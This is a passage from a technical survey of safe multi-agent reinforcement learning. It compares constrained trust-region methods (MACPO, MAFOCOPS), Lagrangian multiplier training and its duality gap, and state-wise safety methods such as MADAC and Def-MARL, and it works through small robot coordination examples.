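Adding up separate predictions can still underestimate the cost. Suppose each robot enters the aisle with probability 0.2, independently of the other, and they collide if both enter. If one robot raises its probability to 0.5, expected collisions rise by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If both do so, expected collisions rise from 0.04 to 0.25. This increase of 0.21 is larger than the 0.12 predicted by adding the two separate increases. The second robot has to calculate its cost using the first robot's new policy, under which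 the same change adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Information-sharing constrained policy optimization (IsCPO), a 2023 method, is designed for shared costs. Zheng and colleagues describe the agents as updating in random order, with each passing information about its update to the next so that later agents can account for how earlier updates affect the shared cost.

*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini et al., 2024) compared a single team limit with equal individual limits, using a multiplier-based method. In a task where simulated rovers must observe points of interest together without colliding, the team limit led to better performance as the number of rovers grew. In two smaller tasks with an opponent, it made no significant difference. The paper's theoretical bound for a team cost doesn't settle how to divide the limit, because it includes the predicted effect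 of only one agent's update. In the example above, it would include one robot's 0.06 but not the other's.

### Where the guarantee weakens in practice

Practical MACPO would not inherit the idealized version's guarantee even if that version had a complete proof, partly because of sampling error. Suppose a team collides in exactly 5% of episodes, which is also its limit. A batch of 100 episodes has a 26% chance of containing three or fewer collisions. The next update is then computed as if the team were at least 0.02 below its cost limit, when it is already at the limit. Errors in the critics' advantage estimates can have the same effect.

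The linear approximation adds another error. If the true rise in cost were x₁ + 2x₁², where x₁ is the change in the first parameter, the step (0.06, 0.08) would add 0.067 instead of the predicted 0.06. The line search can detect this error if it shows up in the recorded data. But that data comes from the old policies, so the line search can't show what happens if the new policies lead the robots into unfamiliar situations.

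The average KL divergence can also stay small when the policy changes a lot in a rare but dangerous state. Suppose close encounters make up 1% of recorded states, and an update changes the policy only there, with a KL divergence of 0.5. The average is then 0.005, which is within the cap of 0.008 that Zhao and colleagues used for MACPO in their main comparison on simulated robots. But a KL divergence of 0.5 is enough to raise a robot's probability of driving on from 50% to about 90%. A cap of 0.008 on the maximum KL divergence across states would have limited that probability to about 56%.

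MACPO's reward predictions also use HATRPO's noisy weights. Each weight is the product of the factors by which the earlier agents' updates changed the probabilities of their recorded actions. If nine agents each made their recorded action 20% more likely, the tenth agent's weight for that step would be 5.2. If each made it 20% less likely, the weight would be 0.13. The cost gradient in Gu and colleagues' pseudocode has no such weight, so it avoids this noise but does not account for the earlier agents' updates.

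Experimental results are mixed on how much these weaknesses matter. MACPO's cost fell to near zero in the 2021 comparison, although MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. But in Zheng and colleagues' transport task with one obstacle, MACPO kept the package clear of the obstacle in only 9.1% of episodes, about as often as MAPPO, and never reached the goal. Their formulation of MACPO accounts for earlier agents' updates when predicting the shared cost, so the missing allowance for those updates is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They don't identify the cause, but their result shows that an algorithm derived from a safety theorem can still produce an unsafe policy.

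### MAFOCOPS: choosing the policy before fitting the network

Zhao and colleagues developed MAFOCOPS as a simpler alternative to MACPO. It still updates agents one at a time but splits each agent's update into two steps. The first finds the best action probabilities as though the agent could choose them freely in every state. The second adjusts the neural network to match those probabilities as closely as possible.

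The first step has a solution that can be written as a formula:

π*(a | s) = π(a | s) · exp( (A_R − w·A_C) / T ) / Z

A_R is the reward advantage of the agent's action, given the new policies of the agents that have already updated, and A_C is its cost advantage. The weight w determines how much the cost counts. A larger T keeps the new policy closer to the old one. Z scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

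For example, suppose a robot is equally likely to enter the aisle or wait. Entering has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5, and waiting has advantages of −1 and −0.5. With T = 2, the best probability of entering is 73% if w = 0, 62% if w = 1 and 38% if w = 3.

The second step reduces the KL divergence between the network's policy and π*, using ordinary gradient steps on small batches of recorded data. It doesn't need the matrix H or a separate recovery step. To keep the policy from moving too far, MAFOCOPS skips recorded states where the policy has already changed by more than δ, and it ends an agent's update once the average change exceeds δ.

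In theory, T and w come from a further optimization problem. In practice, Zhao and colleagues fix T in advance and adjust w gradually, raising it when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when below. MAFOCOPS therefore also has much in common with multiplier methods. Zhao and colleagues also cap w, at 1.3 in their main experiments. With that cap, the robot in the aisle example would become more likely to enter (59%), however far its cost was above the limit.

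On four test tasks, the cap made little difference. MAFOCOPS earned on average 84.5% of HAPPO's reward and incurred 9.9% of its cost with the cap, compared with 79.2% and 12.6% without it.

MAFOCOPS has a bound on how far the cost of the ideal policy π* can exceed its limit. The bound grows with the number of agents:

J_C(π*) ≤ d + K′ · (δ¹ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

K′ is half the K in the MACPO bound. With γ = 0.99, a largest cost advantage of 0.35 and a δ of 0.0125 for each agent, the permitted excess is 87 for one agent and 173 for two. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound for two agents doesn't rule out any possible cost. Like MACPO's, the derivation leaves out the other agents' direct effect on an agent's cost, and the bound doesn't cover errors in fitting the network.

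### How MAFOCOPS compares with MACPO

Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated running robots, with 10 million training steps and five runs per task. They set each limit at half the cost reward-only algorithms incurred after a million steps. For the runs plotted in the main comparison, this gave limits of 50 for the ant, 30 for the half-cheetah and 25 for a robot made of several connected ants. The cost counts the steps on which the robot is too close to a wall or obstacle or, for the ants, has fallen over.

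MACPO and MAFOCOPS both met the cost limits, and MAFOCOPS earned the most reward overall. On the half-cheetah, their final rewards were similar, but MAFOCOPS learned faster. MAFOCOPS also ended with more reward on two simulated robot-hand tasks, which had cost limits of 15 and 110. But on one of these, its cost fell abruptly late in training, while MACPO's reward remained relatively stable.

MAFOCOPS also trained faster. The table shows how many simulation steps each method processed per second, including the time for updates.

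| Robot | Agents | MACPO | MAFOCOPS | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2 | 218 | 270 | 24% |
| Ant | 4 | 130 | 160 | 23% |
| Ant | 8 | 73 | 115 | 58% |
| Half-cheetah | 2 | 298 | 340 | 14% |
| Half-cheetah | 3 | 192 | 229 | 19% |
| Half-cheetah | 6 | 106 | 162 | 53% |

At these speeds, 10 million steps with eight agents take about 38 hours with MACPO and 24 hours with MAFOCOPS. Both methods slow down with more agents because each agent needs its own update. Memory use fell from 66 to 57 mebibytes for the eight-agent ant, but rose slightly for the two-agent half-cheetah.

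The gain in speed is plausible because MAFOCOPS avoids the calculations with H. The gain in reward is harder to interpret because, on the running robots, MAFOCOPS had a KL threshold of 0.0125, compared with 0.008 for MACPO, so its policies could change more in each update. Zhao and colleagues attribute its better performance to eliminating MACPO's approximation errors, but MAFOCOPS also has approximation errors, since the network may not be able to match π* and the gradients are accurate only near the old policy. Comparing the two methods with equal thresholds would help separate these explanations.

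### Later trust-region methods

Some later methods keep MACPO's sequential updates and change other parts of the algorithm. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) adds graph neural networks, which represent agents and their neighbours as connected points. It also repeats the claim that reward never falls and costs stay within their limits if the KL limits are suitable.

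*TRIDENT* (2026) updates the agents in a fixed order and enforces the limits with Lyapunov critics, which are learned functions based on a control-theory technique for showing that a system stays within bounds. Gu and colleagues' recovery formula handles one cost, but with several costs there may be no step that meets all the limits at once. *TRIDENT* addresses this case by considering only the violated limits when it corrects the policy. For example, if a robot collides too often and uses too much energy but is well within its noise limit, the noise limit doesn't influence the direction of the correction.

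HATRPO gives every agent a trust region with the same KL limit, even if one agent has much more to gain from an update than another. Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, instead limit the team's total KL divergence and divide that limit among the agents. Their HATRPO-G method repeatedly selects the agent with the largest predicted gain per unit of KL divergence, while HATRPO-W solves an optimization problem to find the best division.

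For example, suppose two agents have reward gradients of length 5 and 1, and H is the identity matrix. If each agent takes a step of length 0.1, the total gain is 0.60. Steps of 0.139 and 0.028 have the same total KL divergence but gain 0.72. In Shek and colleagues' experiments, both methods improved on HATRPO's final performance by more than 22.5%.

Those experiments had no cost limits. MACPO's theoretical margin depends on the sum of the agents' KL divergences, so a limit on the total would suit it as well as equal limits on each agent. But an agent that takes a larger step relies on its cost prediction further from the recorded data. If that agent is the robot most likely to cause a collision, dividing the total KL limit among agents based on reward alone could make training less safe.

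## Penalizing unsafe behaviour with an adjustable multiplier

A training program can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight during training, instead of checking every update against the cost limits. This weight, called the multiplier, rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while the cost is below it. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance, as a fixed penalty would require.

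*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) describes penalizing unsafe behaviour with an adjustable multiplier as the mainstream approach to cooperative MARL with safety constraints, and proves that it can fail with several agents even if every calculation is exact.

### The Lagrangian method

The method combines reward and cost in a single quantity, the Lagrangian. For one cost with limit d, it is

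L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ is never negative. Suppose an opponent sees the joint policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the cost is above its limit, the opponent can make L as low as it likes by choosing a large λ. If the cost is within its limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = J(π). Against this opponent, the policy with the highest L is therefore the best feasible policy.

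Training reverses the order by first holding λ fixed and searching for the joint policy that maximizes L, which is an ordinary reward problem with the reward r − λ·c. It then changes λ and repeats, aiming for the multiplier that makes the maximum of L smallest. At that multiplier, the maximum is at least the reward of the best feasible policy, and any excess is called the duality gap.

### One round of MAPPO-Lagrangian

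Gu and colleagues introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian alongside MACPO. Despite its name, it updates the agents one after another in a random order, as HAPPO does. Each round has six steps:

1. The agents run their current policies, and the program records the episodes.
2. The critics estimate the reward advantage of each joint action and the cost advantage of each agent's own action.
3. For the first agent, the program computes a combined advantage, A_R − λ·A_C. If the agent has several costs, it subtracts one such term for each.
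4. It takes a gradient step on PPO's clipped objective, using the combined advantage in place of the reward advantage.
5. It updates the multiplier to max(0, λ + η · (cost − limit)), where η is the step size.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 a fixed number of times, then moves on to the next agent and weights the reward advantage by the probability changes of the agents already updated.

This needs only first-order gradients, so it avoids MACPO's calculations with the matrix H. The formula in step 5 slightly simplifies the one Gu and colleagues use, which also includes the predicted effect of the agent's new policy on its cost and multiplies the excess by 1 − γ, so their step sizes are not directly comparable with those of other papers.

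In Gu and colleagues' pseudocode, the multiplier resets to 0 at the start of each agent's update. The first gradient step therefore ignores cost, and if cost is only slightly over its limit, the multiplier may never grow large enough to have much effect. Gu and colleagues used five gradient steps and found that this could be too few early in training, although costs soon settled within their limits. MACPO's cost fell more steadily. Other versions, including the one Chen and colleagues analyse, carry the multiplier over from round to round.

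### The multiplier in numbers

Suppose the limit is 10, the measured cost is 40 and the step size is 0.01. Each update adds 0.01 × (40 − 10) = 0.3 to the multiplier, so it goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.6.

An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 5 has a combined advantage of 2 at first, then 2 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.5, and then 2 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. The first two updates therefore make the action more likely, even though the cost is already four times its limit, and only the third makes it less likely. The combined advantage reaches zero when the multiplier is 0.4, and with a step size of 0.001 the multiplier would take 14 updates to pass that value. This delay is why violations are common early in training.

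The table continues the example with made-up costs, assuming that the two advantages stay the same.

| Update | Measured cost | Multiplier | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.6 | −1 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.9 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.05 | −3.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.05 | −3.25 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.95 | −2.75 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The multiplier keeps rising after the cost starts to fall, because the cost is still above the limit. It then falls slowly, because a cost of 0 is only 10 below the limit and lowers the multiplier by 0.1 per update. The cost has been 0 since update 6, but the updates keep making the action less likely until update 12. The team therefore loses reward it could safely have earned. At update 13 the updates start making the action more likely again, so the cost can rise and the cycle can repeat.

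Clipping adds to the delay. With ε = 0.2, an action with probability 0.5 needs about eight updates to fall below 0.1, and the multiplier may still be rising during those updates.

A larger step size shortens the early violations but makes the swings bigger. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier would jump to 1.5 after one update, and the next update would discourage the action. But if the cost were still 40 at the second update, as in the table, the multiplier would rise to 3, nearly three times its peak in the table. Once the cost reached 0, the multiplier would fall by 0.5 per update instead of 0.1.

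### One agent: switching without a gap

Even with a single agent, training with the multiplier may never settle on one good policy. In the earlier example, a shortcut earns 10 with a cost of 1, a detour earns 6 with no cost, and the limit on average cost is 0.25. The best feasible policy takes the shortcut a quarter of the time and earns 7 on average.

Always taking the shortcut gives the highest L if the multiplier is below 4, and always taking the detour does if it is above 4. At 4, both have L = 7, which equals the reward of the best feasible policy, so there is no duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for single-agent problems in general, and approximately zero if a sufficiently flexible neural network represents the policy.

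But a multiplier of 4 doesn't identify the best policy, because every mixture of the two routes also has L = 7. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point about constrained problems generally. During training, the robot switches between the two routes. Each round on the shortcut raises the multiplier three times as much as a round on the detour lowers it, so it takes the shortcut in about a quarter of the rounds.

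The average over these rounds is exactly the best policy. To use it, the robot can save its policy from every round and pick one at random at the start of each episode. If it keeps only the last policy, it may always take the shortcut, at four times the permitted cost.

### Two robots lifting together

Picking a saved policy at random works for two robots only if both pick the same one. Suppose each robot can lift a load or wait. If both lift, they earn a reward of 1 and incur a cost of 1. If only one lifts, the load tips over and their reward is −1, at no cost. If both wait, the reward and cost are both 0. The average cost must be at most 0.25.

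| Joint policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both always lift | 1 | 1 |
| Both always wait | 0 | 0 |
| Each lifts half the time, independently | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A shared lottery: both lift with probability 0.25, otherwise both wait | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The lottery is the best policy that meets the limit, but robots that randomize independently can't carry it out. If they lift with probabilities p and q, their expected reward is 3pq − p − q and their expected cost is pq. Because p + q is at least 2√(pq), the reward can be positive only if pq is above 4/9, which is well over the limit. The best independent policy is therefore to always wait, which gives a reward of 0.

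The multiplier method compares the values of L:

| Multiplier | Always lift | Always wait | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

No independent policy has a higher L than both of these. The smallest value in the last column is 0.25, at a multiplier of 1. A reward of 0.25 thus appears achievable, but the best feasible independent policy earns 0, so the duality gap is 0.25.

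When the multiplier is close to 1, training switches between always lifting and always waiting. The robots lift in about a quarter of the rounds, so the average cost is within the limit, as in the shortcut example. But if training stops in a round in which they lift, the trained robots will always lift and incur four times the permitted cost. More training or a more accurate critic would not prevent this.

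MAPPO-Lagrangian wouldn't necessarily behave this way, because it changes each policy only slightly per round instead of finding the best joint policy for each multiplier. If both robots always lift and one stops, the other lifts alone and the reward is −1. Continuing to lift is worth 1 − λ, so neither robot stops until the multiplier λ passes 2. Once both wait, neither gains by lifting alone, so they keep waiting even if λ returns to 0. Small steps happen to lead to the best independent policy here, but the violation lasts about twice as long.

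### Why independent choices create a gap

Chen and colleagues trace the gap to the shape of the set of policies. They describe a joint policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and joint action, with later steps counting for less. The reward and the safety requirements are linear in these frequencies. With one agent, the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

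Independence adds an equation for each combination. In the lifting example, one of them is

P(both lift) = P(robot 1 lifts) × P(robot 2 lifts)

The right-hand side multiplies two unknowns, so the set of solutions is not convex, meaning the average of two solutions may not be a solution. For example, suppose we average a policy where both robots always lift with one where both always wait. The result is a policy where they lift together half the time and neither ever lifts alone, which independent robots can't do. No efficient algorithm is known for problems with such equations in general.

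Their argument also gives the size of the gap. For any fixed multiplier, some deterministic policy maximizes L, and robots can follow it without coordinating their random choices. The multiplier method therefore gives the same value whether or not the robots can share a lottery. If they can, the team acts like a single agent and has no duality gap, so this value is the reward of the best lottery. Without a shared lottery, the duality gap is the reward of the best lottery minus the reward of the best independent policy, which is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 in the lifting example.

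In Chen and colleagues' example, two agents each choose between options A and B. They earn 1 per step if their choices match, and they must match on each option at least a small part of the time. With γ = 0.5, the multiplier method predicts a total of 2, but the best independent policy chooses one option with probability 0.25 and earns only 1.25. In their simulation, the multiplier method alternated between always choosing A and always choosing B. Each of these policies violates one of the two requirements, so every policy the method produced was unsafe.

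They also bound how far a policy drawn at random from the training rounds violates its requirements. With more rounds, the bound on the weighted violation shrinks towards twice the duality gap. This bound seems too optimistic. It implies that violations disappear when there is no gap, but the robot with the shortcut has no gap and still exceeds its limit in a quarter of the rounds. The proof appears to fail because it lets a comparison multiplier vary between rounds after an earlier step treated it as fixed. The argument can support a bound on the average cost over all rounds, but not on the violations of individual policies.

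Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, found the same problem in a wider class of games. Agents in these games can have different rewards, as long as a single function, called the potential, tracks how much each agent gains by changing its own policy. When a team shares one reward, that reward is the potential.

An example of the failure has two agents crossing a four-by-four grid to a target. The agents incur a cost of 1 whenever they occupy the same cell, except at the start and the target, and the expected cost must stay below 0.1. The multiplier method can return a policy that makes them collide once in every episode, so the expected cost is ten times the limit.

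A zero gap doesn't guarantee a safe result either. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023), the longer version of the paper, includes a game in which two agents receive a reward of 4 if both choose the second of two actions and 3 otherwise. Choosing the second action together also incurs a cost of 1, and the average cost may not exceed 0.5. In the best policy that meets this limit, one agent always chooses the second action and the other does so half the time, for an average reward of 3.5. The multiplier method's optimal value is also 3.5, at a multiplier of 1. But at that multiplier, choosing the second action together is worth 4 − 1 = 3, the same as every other joint action, so the method may return the policy that always incurs the cost and breaks the limit.

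All these failures come from small games, so they don't show how often the gap matters in realistic tasks. The gap arises when the best way to use the cost allowance is to mix very different joint behaviours. If two robots can keep the cost just within its limit by driving at a moderate speed, they may not need a lottery. This may be one reason why MAPPO-Lagrangian kept costs low on Gu and colleagues' simulated robots, despite having no guarantee of doing so. The gap can also arise when agents compute their multipliers over a communication network, a case that *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) analyses.

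### A shared signal or a shared schedule

The most direct remedy is to give both robots the same random number at the start of each episode. A controller can send the number, or the robots can generate it from a common seed. Both lift if it is below 0.25 and wait otherwise. Any team can use a shared random number to choose together among the policies saved during multiplier training.

The shared signal has to be reliable, because if each robot draws its own number, both lift in only 6.25% of episodes and one lifts alone in 37.5%, for an average reward of −0.31. Even with a shared lottery, the cost stays within the limit only on average, because a quarter of the episodes still have a cost of 1.

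A schedule can sometimes replace the random signal. For example, the robots could lift in every fourth episode. This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the gap. Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, prove that there is no duality gap for cooperative teams whose members each see only part of the situation. They assume:

- an unlimited number of steps, with discounted costs
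- a finite number of actions
- observations from a countable set
- bounded costs at every step
- policies that can depend on everything an agent has observed and done so far.

If some joint policy also meets the limits with room to spare, there is a multiplier that attains the promised value.

They assume no shared random signal and state explicitly that each agent randomizes on its own. But an agent that remembers its history can count steps, so the team can follow a schedule. The policies in Chen and colleagues' analysis depend only on the current state, so they can't follow such a schedule.

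Allowing schedules closes the gap in Chen and colleagues' example. Both agents can choose A on the first step and B on every later step, which meets both requirements and earns the full 2. A schedule also works for the lifting robots if they face the same choice at every step and γ is 0.5. The second step then carries a quarter of the total discounted weight, so lifting only on that step gives them a weighted average of 0.25 for both reward and cost.

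Schedules don't close every gap, however. If γ is 0.1, the first step has 90% of the weight. The robots can't both lift on that step without breaking the limit, and randomizing independently would lose reward. Their best option is to wait once and then always lift, which earns a weighted average of 0.1, while the multiplier method still computes a value of 0.25. This case appears to meet all of Khan and Subramanian's assumptions, even if the robots observe nothing useful. Their theorem therefore seems to need a further condition, such as the shared signal that they exclude.

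Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, propose a different condition. They state that the gap disappears if each agent, acting alone, can bring the shared cost below its limit by a fixed margin, whatever the others do. They also give a way to check this by treating the other agents as one opponent that tries to raise the cost.

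The lifting example is a counterexample to this claim too. Either robot can wait and bring the cost to 0, which is 0.25 below the limit, but the duality gap is still 0.25. The condition means that any one agent can prevent a violation, but it doesn't make the multiplier method safe.

### Updating for safety or reward, without a multiplier

Chen and colleagues propose a method that avoids the duality gap by not using a multiplier. In each round, it goes through the safety requirements in random order and estimates whether the current policies meet them. If it finds a requirement that the policies miss by more than a set tolerance, every agent updates its policy to improve safety on that requirement. Otherwise, every agent updates its policy to increase reward.

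Each agent multiplies the probability of each of its actions by exp(α·Q) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here α is a step size and Q is the action's expected value given the other agents' current policies. The agents therefore still choose their actions independently after each update.

This introduces a different error, because each agent evaluates its own action separately. Suppose both lifting robots are waiting. If only one starts lifting, the cost doesn't change, but if both start, it rises by 1. Chen and colleagues define the advantage gap as the largest such difference between the joint advantage and the sum of the individual advantages. It is zero only if the value of a joint action splits into separate contributions from each agent.

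Their error bound contains the advantage gap divided by (1 − γ)². When γ = 0.99, this term is 10,000 times the gap. If rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, the bound is therefore uninformative once the gap reaches about 0.01.

The result can also depend on the robots' initial policies. If each lifting robot initially lifts 20% of the time, a robot that lifts usually does so alone, so both learn to wait. If each initially lifts 40% of the time, lifting has a higher expected reward than waiting, and both lift more often until the cost reaches its limit. They then stay near 50%, which is safe but gives an average reward of −0.25, lower than the reward for doing nothing.

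Neither approach is always better. On the example with matching choices, Chen and colleagues' method came close to the best independent policy from all five starting points tested, while the multiplier method never produced a safe policy. In a second example, the agents earn a reward only if both choose A, and their choices must match almost all the time. The multiplier method found the best policy, always choosing A, in one round.

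Their own method failed from every starting point where the two agents' probabilities of choosing A add up to 1, including the natural one where both choose at random. Each agent moves towards the option that the other currently prefers, and their changes cancel out. The safety score never rises above 1, which is below the required 1.8.

### Changing one agent at a time from a safe start

Alatur and colleagues avoid the gap in another way, with a form of coordinate ascent. Training starts from a joint policy that meets every limit. In each round, every agent finds its best policy within the limits while the others keep theirs fixed. The algorithm then adopts only the policy change that gives its agent the largest gain, and stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount.

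When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, which has no duality gap. The agent can therefore use a multiplier method and combine the policies from different rounds into one policy whose reward and cost equal their averages. If the policy from each of these calculations meets the limits exactly, the joint policy stays feasible throughout.

The procedure ends at an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy within the limits. With n agents, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, this takes at most 2nH/ε rounds. For two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1, the maximum is 240 rounds. On the grid, the agents ended up colliding with probability 0.1, the most the cost limit allowed.

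A safe starting policy can be hard to find. With only one cost, training can look for one by minimizing that cost and ignoring reward, since some deterministic policy achieves the minimum and the agents can follow it independently. With several costs, the search may take a lot of computation. If the single-agent calculations allow even small violations, the procedure can also get stuck at an unsafe joint policy that isn't an equilibrium.

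The equilibrium can also be much worse than the best joint policy. For example, if the lifting robots started by always waiting, they would keep waiting under coordinate ascent even if the limit were raised to 1.

Alatur and colleagues' guarantees cover games with a finite number of states and actions, not neural networks. If the agents must also stay within the limits while learning how the environment works, the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε multiplies it by about 32. If they can instead query a simulator from any state, the bound grows as 1/ε³, and halving ε multiplies it by about 8.

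The agents also have to take turns updating their policies, because each needs the others' policies to stay fixed while it calculates its own update. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) removes this requirement. Its agents learn independently and still reach an approximate equilibrium within the limits, although that equilibrium, too, can earn much less reward than the best feasible policy.

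## Preventing violations at every step

A state-wise constraint applies at every step, so it rules out even the occasional collision that a limit on average cost permits. To satisfy it, a team must avoid unsafe states and states that make a violation inevitable, such as two robots approaching each other too fast to stop in time.

### Safe now but already doomed

A vehicle driving straight at a wall at speed v, with maximum braking a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If a is 2 metres per second squared, that is 4 metres at a speed of 4 metres per second, so a vehicle moving that fast is already doomed 3 metres from the wall. The vehicle can stay safe only from states where

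distance to the wall ≥ v²/(2a)

These states form a controlled invariant set. Every state in such a set is safe and has at least one action that keeps the vehicle in the set. A vehicle that always picks such an action stays safe indefinitely. For a team, the definition applies to joint actions, and the largest such set contains every state from which some joint policy can keep the team safe.

Li and Azizan describe this set with a safety value. Let m(x) be the safety margin, such as the distance to the wall, which is negative in unsafe states. For a given joint policy and starting state,

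V(x₀) = smallest value of γₛᵗ⁺¹ · m(x_t) over all steps t ≥ 0

where γₛ is a discount factor just below 1. If the margins on three successive steps are 3, 1 and −1 and γₛ is 0.9, the discounted margins are 2.7, 0.81 and −0.73. The safety value is at most −0.73, so the first state is doomed under this policy even though its own margin is 3. The value also satisfies V(x) = γₛ · min( m(x), V(next state) ), so a critic can learn it from recorded steps.

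Discounting never changes a margin's sign, but it makes safe states hard to distinguish from states that lead to a violation. On a path that stays safe forever, the discounted margins shrink towards 0, so every safe state has a value of exactly 0. A state that leads to a violation of size 1 after 50 steps has a value of about −0.005, and a neural network can easily be off by more than that. Many related methods add a term, (1 − γₛ)·m(x), that gives safe states with some margin a positive value. Li and Azizan omit it for simplicity but note that their method also works with such variants.

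### Learning the safe set one agent at a time

In Li and Azizan's method, each agent has a safety policy, trained to raise the safety value regardless of reward, and a task policy, trained to earn the reward.

Finding the safest joint action directly for ten agents with five actions each would mean comparing nearly ten million combinations in every state. Instead, the agents update their safety policies one after another, which takes 50 comparisons per state. Li and Azizan prove that these updates end at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise the safety value by changing only its own safety policy.

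That equilibrium can miss safe states. Suppose two robots are carrying a load towards an obstacle that they will hit in three steps. Putting the load down together is safe, but if only one robot lets go, the load tips over on the next step. With violations of size 1 and γₛ = 0.9, the safety value is −0.66 if both carry on, −0.81 if one lets go and 0 if both put the load down. Neither robot can improve the value by letting go alone, so training wrongly treats a violation as unavoidable from that state. This error is on the cautious side. Which safe states the agents find depends on their initial policies and the order of the updates.

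Outside the set found so far, each agent's task policy copies its safety policy. Inside it, the agents again take turns. Each chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those that lead to another state in the set, given the other agents' current actions. The first agent's choice therefore always leaves the second a safe option, which is to keep its current action.

However, it can leave the second agent with little room to improve. Suppose two robots in an aisle must keep their combined speed at or below 2 metres per second, and both drive at 0.8. Each metre per second adds 2 to the reward for robot 1 and 3 for robot 2. If robot 1 updates first, it speeds up to 1.2 and robot 2 has to stay at 0.8, for a total reward of 4.8. The highest safe total is 6, with robot 1 stopped and robot 2 driving at 2. But neither robot can now increase the reward by changing only its own speed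 without breaking the limit. This is a generalized Nash equilibrium, and Li and Azizan prove that the method converges to one.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, exact values and agents that observe the full state. It extends to environments with chance events only if every possible outcome is safe. If a robot's brakes had a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, no state in which the robot is driving towards a wall would meet this condition.

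### The neural-network version and its tests

Agents that control motors choose from a continuous range of actions, so a program can't list the safe ones. The practical algorithm, multi-agent dual actor-critic (MADAC), instead gives each agent a multiplier on the estimated safety value. The multiplier rises when the average estimate over states classed as safe is negative and falls when it is positive. But under the formula above, the exact value is never positive, so the multiplier could never fall if the estimates were perfect. Overestimates in some states can also keep the average from revealing a dangerous action in another. The guarantee of safety at every step therefore doesn't apply to MADAC.

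In Li and Azizan's experiments, several agents control the joints of one simulated robot, which earns reward mainly by moving forward quickly.

| Robot | Agents | Requirements at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2 or 3 | Torso angle between −0.3 and 0.3, speed at most 2.5 |
| Walker | 2 or 3 | Torso height between 1.0 and 1.8, speed at most 1.5 |
| Ant | 2 or 4 | Torso height between 0.2 and 1.0, limited rotation, no contact with zigzag walls |

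The experiments compared MADAC with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and two reward-only methods, HAPPO and HASAC, using five training runs each. The results are training curves rather than tables, and there were no hardware tests. The reward-only methods violated the requirements heavily on all six set-ups. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. It violated the requirements less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian on the walker and the ant, and about as rarely on the half-cheetah. MACPO did worst of the three, and never learned to avoid violations even on the half-cheetah.

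MADAC was not always safe during training. On the half-cheetah task, it first learned to run faster than the speed limit and only later slowed down, so it had more violations than MACPO early on.

Some of MADAC's advantage in reward over MAPPO-Lagrangian probably comes from building on HASAC, which reuses old experience, while MAPPO-Lagrangian builds on PPO. On the ant, MADAC even earned much more reward than HAPPO, a PPO-based method that ignores safety. A version of MAPPO-Lagrangian built on HASAC would be a fairer comparison.

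### Def-MARL: a bound on the task cost

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, take a different approach. Their algorithm, Def-MARL, minimizes a task cost J, which is the reward with its sign reversed, and permits no violations at all. Let G be the worst violation on any future step, which is positive if the team ever becomes unsafe. The epigraph form of the problem adds a variable z, an upper bound on the task cost:

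find the smallest z for which some joint policy has max( G, J − z ) ≤ 0

The maximum is at most 0 only if the policy is safe and its task cost is no higher than z. Suppose a robot has three possible policies. The last three columns give the maximum for different values of z.

| Policy | J | G | z = 4 | z = 5 | z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brake when necessary | 5 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
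| Stay well clear | 9 | −0.4 | 5 | 4 | −0.4 |

For each z, training looks for the policy with the lowest maximum. At z = 4, that policy never brakes, but its maximum is positive, so no safe policy stays within that limit. At z = 10, the policy stays well clear, which is safe but wasteful. The smallest z that allows a safe policy is 5, and training with that z gives the best safe policy.

### Why the extra variable trains more steadily than a multiplier

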